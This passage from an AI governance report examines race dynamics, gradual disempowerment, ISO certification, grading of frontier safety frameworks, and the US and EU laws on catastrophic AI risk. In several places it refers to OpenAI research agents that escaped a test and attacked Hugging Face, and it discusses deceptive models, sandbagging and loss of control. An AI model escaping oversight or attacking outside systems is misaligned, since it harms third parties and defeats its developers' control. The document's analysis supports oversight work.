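A developer may know that a safeguard is worthwhile and still drop it because of what a rival might do. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend three months on a safety test. If only one skips the test, it takes $1 billion of sales from the other. Each skipped test adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs $500 billion. The developer responsible can lose at most the $20 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $0.2 billion. The table gives one developer's expected gain or loss.

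| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 0 | -$1 billion |
| Developer skips the test | +$0.8 billion | -$0.2 billion |

Each company is $0.8 billion better off if it skips the test, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and end up slightly worse off than if both had tested. People outside the two companies bear an expected loss of $9.6 billion, which neither company has to count.

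The strength of this pressure in practice is less certain. Anthropic's looser pledge on pausing fits the argument, but OpenAI's expensive pauses in 2026 fit it less well.

Experiments with AI agents are also inconclusive. Hammond and colleagues describe one in which agents played a game that tests cooperation, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Claude kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, while cooperation among agents based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined. Competition evidently affects some models differently from others, and a game between agents is poor evidence about companies with shareholders, regulators and reputations.

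### Sudden and accumulative catastrophe

Capability thresholds are best suited to a disaster with an identifiable cause, such as one model that helps someone build a weapon. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. A decisive catastrophe happens through an abrupt, large-scale event caused by an extremely capable AI system. An accumulative one happens when many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse.

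Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-made falsehoods have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. A healthier society might recover, but this one has lost the trust and reserves it would need, and the blackout leads to financial collapse, riots and war.

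The scenario is a thought experiment, with no data on how likely any of its steps are. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years, so the example also supports the opposite conclusion. It is much easier to accept the weaker claim that accumulated damage could turn a bad shock into a catastrophe, even if not an existential one. Engineers already assume something similar about power grids, as do financial regulators about banks.

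### The gradual loss of human influence

There may not need to be a collapse at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society while it continues to run smoothly. (Kulveit and Kasirzadeh are also among Hammond's co-authors, so these are not three independent sources of concern.)

They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people take deliberate action, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy something, and partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep the population healthy and educated. If AI can do the work more cheaply, this reason weakens, and strikes and protests lose leverage. Anyone who refuses to replace people with AI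 may lose out to a competitor who replaces them.

Even when AI systems do what they are told, attempts to fix the problem in one place can make it worse in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed. But people would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

Employers' own assessments would miss a large fall in the share of national income paid as wages. In the US, that share is about 60%. If every employer reduced the share of its income that it spends on wages by 3% a year, the national share would fall to about 33% after 20 years. In any one year, though, an employer's assessment would list only a few redundancies, with proper notice and severance pay.

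No experiment supports this forecast, and the 60% figure is partly evidence against it because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, the figure has held fairly steady through a century of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate step, in which people first lose out to teams of people and AI assistants whose work reflects human values less and less. It also argues for this decline without presenting observations of it.

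Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. This is a good reason not to treat the disaster as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-run surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective, but that applies mainly to a late stage. Earlier on, workers and voters would still have considerable leverage if they knew what was happening. Jedlička also warns that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself be highly disruptive.

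People would therefore need a way to measure the loss while they could still act on it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create. Researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment even in the narrower military field, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

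Whether an assessment finds a harm can depend on what it measures. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) distinguishes between whether an outcome is still possible and whether a person can bring it about by their own actions. A tenant whose landlord hands all repairs to an AI agent may still get a working boiler, but only when the agent decides. An assessment that measured only which outcomes are possible would miss the tenant's loss of influence.

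### What impact assessments can catch

Responsible-AI methods have an advantage over capability thresholds for harms of this kind, because impact assessors already work downstream, where people use AI. Chin observes that gradual loss of control has no single responsible agent or defining event, so much of the work of managing it has to happen there.

Suppose a town council wants an AI system to decide planning applications. A test for dangerous capabilities would find nothing, because the system can't build weapons or hack computers. An impact assessor would ask who stands to lose. Residents might say that they would no longer have an official to argue with, and junior planners might say that they would lose the simple cases they learn from. The assessor might also notice that the council could not easily leave its supplier once its experienced staff had gone. People affected by a slow harm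 often notice it before it appears in statistics, which is a good reason to consult them.

The frameworks provide some basis for addressing these harms. An organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has to assess its AI systems' consequences for societies as well as individuals. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, governments should prevent companies from abusing dominant positions in the AI market.

Suppose 300 councils buy the same system and each cuts two planning jobs. Every council's assessment may correctly describe this as a minor effect. Together they have cut 600 jobs, and ten years later the country may have too few experienced planners to tell whether the system's decisions are good. The planners' union might see this coming, because many of the councils would consult it, but it could not make any of them stop, and each could truthfully reply that its own two jobs make almost no difference.

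Impact assessment can thus reveal the direction of a slow harm, but the methods in these frameworks don't add up the effects across organisations or make anyone responsible for the total. Kasirzadeh describes a related gap, in which separate groups assess social risks and catastrophic risks, and nobody follows how social risks might build up into catastrophic ones.

### Adding up the risks

The hospitals could begin by sharing their incident reports. If each has a 10% chance per year of seeing the model miss a particular dangerous combination of drugs, a typical hospital will see it about once a decade and may put it down to bad luck. A hundred hospitals that pool their reports will see about ten cases a year. Since 1976, US pilots have reported safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA. Hospitals would probably need similar protection, because staff will hesitate to write reports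 that lead straight to lawsuits.

Someone also has to know which organisations depend on the same supplier. Hammond and colleagues discuss "ecosystem graphs", which record how datasets, models and products depend on one another. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks and insurers to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, which supervisors can use to find the most critical suppliers. A register for AI would have to include each model's version and what it was built on. Suppliers' descriptions might not be enough, judging by the near-identical models from Google and Writer, so the register's keepers should also compare the models' mistakes. They would have to keep the details confidential, because a list of which model each hospital relies on would be very useful to an attacker.

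Tests with many agents could find some failures that appear only when systems interact. Testers can't try every combination, since 20 products make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. They could use the register to choose products that already work together in hospitals or markets, then add a faulty agent and a hostile one to see how far the damage spreads. Rival developers may not want to share unreleased models. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange such tests, for instance through their AI safety institutes.

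A stress test would check whether everyone's emergency plans work at the same time. Bank regulators do this by giving all large banks the same imagined recession. For the hospitals, the scenario might be that the most popular model gives wrong answers for two days. Each hospital might plan to bring in 20 temporary pharmacists from the same agency, which has 300. Any one plan would work alone, but a hundred hospitals would need 2,000 pharmacists, and the agency would run out after supplying fifteen hospitals.

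Once the total is known, somebody needs the power to act on it, because each hospital has an incentive to choose the best model for itself. Suppose the best model has a 1% chance of failure, the second best has 2%, and the two fail independently. If half the hospitals switched to the second, the expected number of failures would rise from 1 to 1.5, but the chance that all hundred fail together would drop from 1% to 0.02%. The country might accept that exchange, but no hospital would volunteer for the worse model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, that a shared method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

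A public body could limit how much of a sector relies on one model. It could also require suppliers to send each update to five hospitals before the other 95, so that a fault that appears quickly would do a twentieth of the damage. In fast markets, it could require automatic pauses like the one in 2010. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of such bodies, one for each sector, that share data as financial regulators do, along with central oversight of the most advanced AI development. Without shared data, a hospital regulator can't tell whether the power company uses the same model.

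Gradual loss of influence is much harder to deal with in this way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on income from AI and rules that reserve critical decisions for people, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more money such a rule costs, the greater the temptation to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. A powerful public body might add to the problem by handing its own work to AI, since people would then depend on one more institution that no longer needed them. It should therefore at least publish its totals, so that voters, unions and journalists can check them and press for action without waiting for the body to decide.

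## Who checks compliance and what happens after a breach

A public body that compiles figures from companies relies on those companies to report accurately, so somebody has to check the figures. Nearly every safeguard discussed so far, whether a capability threshold, a 30-minute rule or a named supervisor, makes little difference if a company can ignore it undetected or without consequences. Responsible-AI frameworks mostly leave companies to check themselves. Certifiers, researchers and a few governments have begun to check from outside, but usually against rules that the company wrote itself.

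### What an ISO certificate verifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the three leading responsible-AI frameworks that comes with an outside check, since neither NIST nor the OECD sends inspectors. A company that wants a certificate has to show an auditor that it has a management system and uses it. ISO (2023) requires a written AI policy, criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, a risk assessment method that gives consistent results when repeated, and a plan for treating the risks found. The company must also write a "statement of applicability", in which it lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out others. Designated managers must approve whatever risk remains.

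None of this sets an acceptable level of risk. Suppose one developer accepts at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance that its model helps to cause mass deaths, and another accepts one in a hundred. If both write the figure down, assess their models against it and have a manager sign for the remaining risk, both could get a certificate, and the second would probably find it easier. An auditor could fault the second developer for a sloppy assessment, but not for choosing one in a hundred. Certifiers also work from samples. EY CertifyPoint (2026) mentions the "inherent limitations" of this method on a certificate it issued to Google under a different management standard.

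Several leading developers have gone through the process. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate from Schellman, an accredited certifier, in January 2025. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google's cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app as certified. Microsoft has a certificate for the models it offers through Azure and for a security product. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, got one for four services in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later "with no findings", meaning the auditors found no fault with the management system. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company maintains a management system under the standard for its consumer and business products and models. That page shows a certification badge, but the welcome text of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists only the company's other ISO certificates.

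Most of these certificates cover things that customers buy. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for customers, so it was arguably outside the system that OpenAI describes. Google Cloud acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", and Manfra (2024) introduces it in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* as a response to concerns about bias, fairness, transparency, privacy and security. Anthropic presents its certificate as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, but the standard did not require such a policy. Thirteen months after the certification, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause, and the standard did not prevent this.

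A certificate still has some value because the company has to keep records, assign responsibilities and correct the faults that its auditors find. Better internal communication might have brought OpenAI's early warnings to someone who understood them. But a customer would be wrong to take the certificate as evidence that a model is safe.

### Grading the frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks deal with dangerous models directly, so they are a better place to look for limits on catastrophic risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and divided them into four equally weighted groups. One criterion is whether a company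 defines the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a maximum number of deaths from biological weapons.

A framework that doesn't mention a practice scores 0% on it. A bare mention scores 10%, a partial treatment 25%, a decent one 50%, a thorough one 75%, an excellent one 90% and an exemplary one 100%. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed every score. The table shows some of the results.

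| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
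| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row shows a hypothetical company that copies the best practice of its peers on each criterion. It would score three times the median. Its lead over the median is largest in governance, where companies can adopt practices from banks and airlines, and smallest in risk analysis, where Stelling and colleagues suspect that good methods may not exist yet.

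The companies did best on rules for deciding whether a model may go ahead, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. Nine scored zero for committing to look for risks that nobody has listed yet. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. Eight had no executive in charge of risk, and seven gave no role to internal auditors. All 12 scored zero for promising that outside evaluators could write their reports without interference.

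Some of the low scores reflect a demanding benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational and which is based on practices that nuclear power had decades to develop. Campos, who led the work that supplied the criteria, is also one of the graders, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings depend heavily on what the graders count. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other evidence of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

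More basically, a high score doesn't show that the rules are good. A company could get full marks for clearly defining a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

### Whether companies keep their promises

A grade for a company's document also doesn't measure its conduct. A company could score too high by writing an excellent document and ignoring it, or too low because its document is thin even though its private practices are strong. The few cases outsiders can check are not encouraging. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so.

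xAI published a draft in February 2025 that contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and did so without the model card in which it had promised to share test results. The final framework followed in August without those thresholds. Nothing shows that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but it published no explanation that would rule this out. The same revision changed "would" to "may" in several places, including the promise to notify the police of certain threats.

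Google DeepMind also weakened some of its commitments in 2025. It removed the example of twice the 2020 to 2024 pace from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, leaving the threshold without a number. It replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Some of these changes may be sensible. Anthropic made a larger change when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, but it at least published its reasons at length, so critics could argue with them.

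These cases became known because the broken or altered promise concerned something public. An outsider can see that a model card is missing, but not that a company ran a test once when it had promised to run it monthly. To expose that, someone needs access to the company's records and permission to report what they find.

### Four sets of binding rules

Some of these promises now have legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. California's SB 53 became the first US state law of its kind after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it amended in 2026 to match California's law more closely. Illinois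 became the third state when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | Risks named | Internal deployment | Outside audit | Incident reporting | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Mainly for models that also reach the market | No yearly audit; outside testing under the Code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
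| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from listed causes | Confidential summaries of risk to the state | None | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
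| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | The developer's framework must cover it | Yearly from January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's figure of more than 50 casualties. All four regimes cover some use of models inside the company, which the leading responsible-AI frameworks neglect. In California, the public may learn little from this, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law.

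The Illinois audits are the biggest innovation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. For instance, an auditor could discover that a company had run a monthly test only once. However, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for the developer's framework. The developer still chooses the level of risk, as with an ISO certificate. If it wrote in its framework only that it "may consider" a pause, the auditor could not count its decision to keep going as a breach.

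SB 53 allows fines when a large developer breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less, and their lawyers will prefer "may" to "will" in a document that can be used against them. The remedy is for the law to specify more of what the framework must contain, such as a numerical limit or a list of events that end a test.

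Illinois also relies on employee reports to find breaches. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously, give those employees monthly updates and summarise the reports for directors every quarter. An engineer may quickly notice a problem that an auditor would miss. Under these rules, the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May 2026 would have had another way to raise the alarm, though directors might not have read the quarterly summary until after the attack in July.

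### What counts as an incident

The starting point of a reporting period matters more than its length. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning of it, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it would easily have met a deadline counted from that discovery. If the 72 hours had started when staff found the compromised service on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack.

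But an escape of that kind might not count as an incident. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited certain categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out, so lawyers could argue about whether it covered ExploitGym.

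Aviation regulators take the opposite approach and collect reports of near misses, because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. This is another reason to require companies to report an AI system's escape from a test, even if it causes no harm. Companies would send in many trivial reports, but a regulator could sort them by severity and learn from escapes that would otherwise go unreported.

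### A federal challenge and a short record

The three state laws may not survive in their present form. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't itself overturn a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. It evidently did not deter New York, which enacted its law the same month, or Illinois, which enacted its own seven months later.

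Levi and colleagues describe the result as a patchwork. A single federal law would be simpler to follow, but whether it would be safer depends on its contents. A federal law with yearly audits and large fines would improve on all three state laws, while one that only blocked the state laws would leave the United States with voluntary promises.

It is too early to judge these laws by their results. California's has been in force only since January 2026, the EU could not impose fines on developers of general-purpose models until August, and the other two start in January 2027.

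### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which would fix some of the most common gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

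Earlier that month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period and sees internal data, so it can notice what a yearly audit would miss. Both companies have since given outsiders some access. METR assessed Anthropic's pace in October, and OpenAI made agreements with four outside firms, including Apollo Research and Goodfire.

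The METR assessment gave outsiders an estimate that they could not have made themselves, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence they saw. METR was free to disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions, which is more than any of the 12 graded frameworks had promised, but it could not make Anthropic act on those conclusions.

An evaluator in this position also depends on the company for future access, and the company may not invite it back if its reports are too harsh. A law could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting the evaluator send its full findings to a regulator in confidence. The company's trade secrets would stay private, but the company would no longer decide alone who saw the evidence.

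### A company that cannot pay for the damage

For ordinary harms, the threat of a lawsuit can deter companies much as a regulator would. If the retailer's hiring tool discriminates, rejected applicants can sue, and the retailer can pay them. So even without inspections, it has a financial reason to fix the tool in advance.

This reasoning fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns, as it did for the two developers that skipped a safety test. Suppose one of them, worth $20 billion, could spend $300 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would save society 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion a year, which is far more than it costs. But it would save the owners only 0.5% of their $20 billion, or $100 million a year, so they are $200 million a year better off without it. Doubling the damages that victims could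 claim would not change the owners' incentive, because a $20 billion claim is already enough to bankrupt the company.

In general, a company that cares only about money will buy a safeguard if

Δp × min(H, A) + q × F > c

Here Δp is how much the safeguard reduces the chance of an accident, H is the harm, A is the company's assets, and c is the cost of the safeguard. F is the fine for not having the safeguard, and q is the chance that somebody notices it is missing. A lawsuit after the accident affects only the first term, which stops growing with H once H exceeds A. Inspectors and fines affect the second term, and they can act before anyone has been hurt.

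In the example, q × F must exceed $200 million. If auditors catch 80% of missing safeguards, the fine must exceed $250 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would need to prove more than 250 violations. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the level at which SB 53's full duties begin, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which would also have been far too low. Under the EU's rules, a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million. That would be just enough if auditors caught 80% of missing safeguards, but not if they caught half.

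The formula leaves out a lot. Executives care about their reputations and presumably don't want to cause a disaster, and OpenAI paused training at great expense without any law requiring it. But the least careful company matters most, and the formula may describe that company's behaviour best.

Compulsory insurance would help a little, since an insurer would want to inspect the safeguards before setting a price. US nuclear operators have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is only about 3% of the loss in this example.

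A regulator that can stop a model doesn't have to work out the right fine. The FAA can ground an aircraft without first estimating the damage a crash would cause, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The three state laws rely on civil penalties. A regulator that can only impose penalties will probably act too late when the risk is catastrophic.

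### Cost, competence and capture

Companies object first to the cost. If audits, reports and extra staff came to $10 million a year, this would be 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but only 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion, so strict rules could protect the largest companies from competition. California and Illinois mostly answer this objection by reserving their heaviest duties for large developers, but this leaves smaller ones with lighter duties. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. A rule based on what a model can do, with public money to help small developers pay for tests, would cover those models and be fairer than an exemption based on revenue.

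There are probably also too few competent auditors. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, or hope to. An incompetent audit could be worse than none if it falsely reassures people. Illinois has detailed requirements on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and companies have until 2028 to find auditors who meet them. But each developer will still choose and pay its own auditor. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting than for the audit, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from doing most such consulting for companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. AI auditing will probably need similar rules and inspections, preferably before the first scandal.

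Other critics consider detailed rules premature because tests can't yet establish much about a model. If a legislature had written the best tests of 2024 into law, developers might still be running them. This is a good argument against fixing particular tests in a statute, but not against outside enforcement. Judging by the grading by Stelling and colleagues, lawmakers could start with governance practices, since good ones already exist and most companies haven't adopted them. A law could require an executive in charge of risk, internal auditors and freedom for evaluators to publish, and leave the tests to a regulator that can revise them every few months.

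The last worry is that companies will gain control over the people who are supposed to oversee them. Companies know more than any official, can offer better-paid jobs, and already help write the rules. The Daily Herald reported that amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications and protecting proprietary information. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether this was useful expertise or a successful attempt to soften the law.

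Aviation, usually the model for AI safety, has had this problem too. The FAA left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the second, regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Overlapping regulators are expensive and often annoying to deal with, but a company would find it much harder to win over several than one.

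## One extended framework or two separate ones

A developer that already follows NIST's framework could handle catastrophic risk within it, or a separate set of rules could apply only to the few companies that build the most capable models. Frameworks can overlap, which causes problems similar to those of overlapping regulators. Several groups have tried extending an existing framework since 2022, with mixed results.

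### Guidance written for NIST's first version

Before NIST finished its framework, it had already raised catastrophic risk in a 2021 concept paper, which mentioned managing "the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems". But NIST wanted guidance that companies could act on, and most of what it had on this subject was high-level principle. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) tried to supply something more practical. They recommended guidance for the first version of the framework only if it was clear, affordable, possible to check and likely to stay useful for ten years, and they listed the rest for later.

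Their main proposal for the first version was to change how organisations rate the size of a harm. They took a scale that NIST already used in cybersecurity and added factors that could make a harm catastrophic for society. These include the same failure in many critical services at once, bias that affects a large part of the population in the same way, dangerous uses beyond the intended one, and badly specified goals. They also told assessors not to ignore a severe scenario just because nobody could yet measure its probability. An assessor who followed this advice would be much less likely to overlook a product's possible use in making biological weapons because it was meant for something else.

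For general-purpose models, they sketched a profile, a supplement that adapts a general framework to one type of system. It listed three high-risk factors: a model's ability to improve recursively by changing its own algorithms or architecture, its ability to adapt during use, and a channel to the outside world, such as web forms. The profile suggested that developers consider installing off-switches in data centres before training began, giving a model only the access it needed, and increasing computing power no more than threefold between rounds of tests. A hundredfold increase would then take five steps, giving developers a chance to discover new abilities at each.

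Some of this reads like advice for preventing the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had already intended to keep those agents off the internet. It lacked a way to enforce the rule.

The weakness is that developers would only have to "consider" most of the precautions. One of these is setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, for example by not building an agent that could cause physical harm and had a "substantial chance" of pursuing the wrong goals undetected. Barrett and colleagues didn't put a number on "substantial". They also had no measure for recursive improvement, and listed finding one among the ideas that needed more research.

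### The profiles that followed

Much of the same team then wrote the supplement at the University of California, Berkeley. The current version, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), is usually called the Berkeley profile. It follows NIST's four functions and sets out nine high-priority steps as a minimum for developers.

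Here the advice to consider a threshold has become an instruction to set one. Developers must also repeat the nine steps whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development, deployment or investment. This ties the consequence to a particular decision, which NIST's advice to cease does not do. But the limit is as vague as NIST's, because the example given for this step is NIST's advice to cease.

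The profile is clearer about who does what, assigning each task to whichever organisation in the supply chain has substantially more information or ability to do it than the others. For example, a model's developer, rather than a law firm using it to draft contracts, would test whether it could help with weapons. Version 1.1 also added material on sandbagging and on models that recognise their situation. It mostly left AI agents for later. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a separate 67-page profile for them, published in February 2026.

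NIST's own Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, covers 12 risks. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as bias, privacy and copyright, but not loss of control or self-improvement. NIST suggests that developers plan tests for weapons and hacking abilities before they build highly capable models, and plan how to halt a system whose risk is unacceptable. The profile is thorough. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents, and 203 of them came from this profile, more than from any other source. The Berkeley profile supplied 80. The number of measures in a document has little to do with how much risk they remove.

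In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security controls for cloud services, also took up the idea by drafting an annex on catastrophic risk.

### One framework in China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, treats both kinds of risk together from the start. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society, so it covers discrimination as well as help with weapons and the loss of human control. An organisation grades its risk by the setting, the system's capability and how widely people use it. In principle, this lets one framework put light duties on a shop's chatbot and heavy ones on an agent that does AI research.

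| Document | Main addition | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, guidance for NIST | Catastrophic factors in impact ratings; recursive improvement as a high-risk factor | Developers consider setting their own | They consider not building or deploying the system |
| Barrett and colleagues, Berkeley profile | Nine minimum steps for developers of general-purpose models | Developers set their own | A decision at each major stage on whether to proceed |
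| NIST's Generative AI Profile | 12 risks, including help with weapons | Organisations set their own | A plan to halt the system |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Ordinary and extreme risks in one classification | Graded risk levels, with no numerical ceiling on catastrophe | Recommended safeguards, without penalties |

All four documents make a developer more likely to notice an extreme risk. None sets a limit on how much of that risk is acceptable, and all are voluntary.

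The Chinese case also suggests that a shared framework doesn't remove the demand for a specialised one. Version 1.0, from 2024, already covered both kinds of risk, but in July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a separate framework for frontier models. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that are never acceptable and "yellow lines" that give early warning of them.

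### What standards and developers can borrow from each other

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, examined how much the two traditions have in common. It compared the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894.

The standards were better than developers' frameworks at explaining why a rule exists. Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards when a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions. Under the standards' approach, the developer would also have to define the risk, explain why the threshold is 60% instead of 40%, and connect the score to the likelihood and severity of an attack. Developers' frameworks often leave these things implicit. The standards also call for sufficient staff and money, while most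 developers' frameworks are unclear about resources. In addition, the standards separate the managers who handle risk from the people who oversee them, and require the organisation to check whether its whole risk-management system is adequate.

Developers have thresholds, tests that trigger safeguards, and in some cases procedures for reporting serious incidents and bringing in outside testers. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover incident reporting, and standards of this kind rarely include outside testing. Developers can also revise their documents much faster than ISO, and especially IEC, which can go up to 12 years between reviews. However, some developers have used this speed to weaken their promises, whereas a standard that takes years to change is hard to weaken shortly before a launch.

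Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two frameworks. Under a future standard for frontier AI, a developer would list its options in advance (proceed, add safeguards, withhold the model or stop development) and tie each to a test result. This seems sensible, but the study compared texts, so it can't show whether a combined document would change what companies do. Several of its authors also work for standards organisations, which have an interest in more standards.

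### The case for extension

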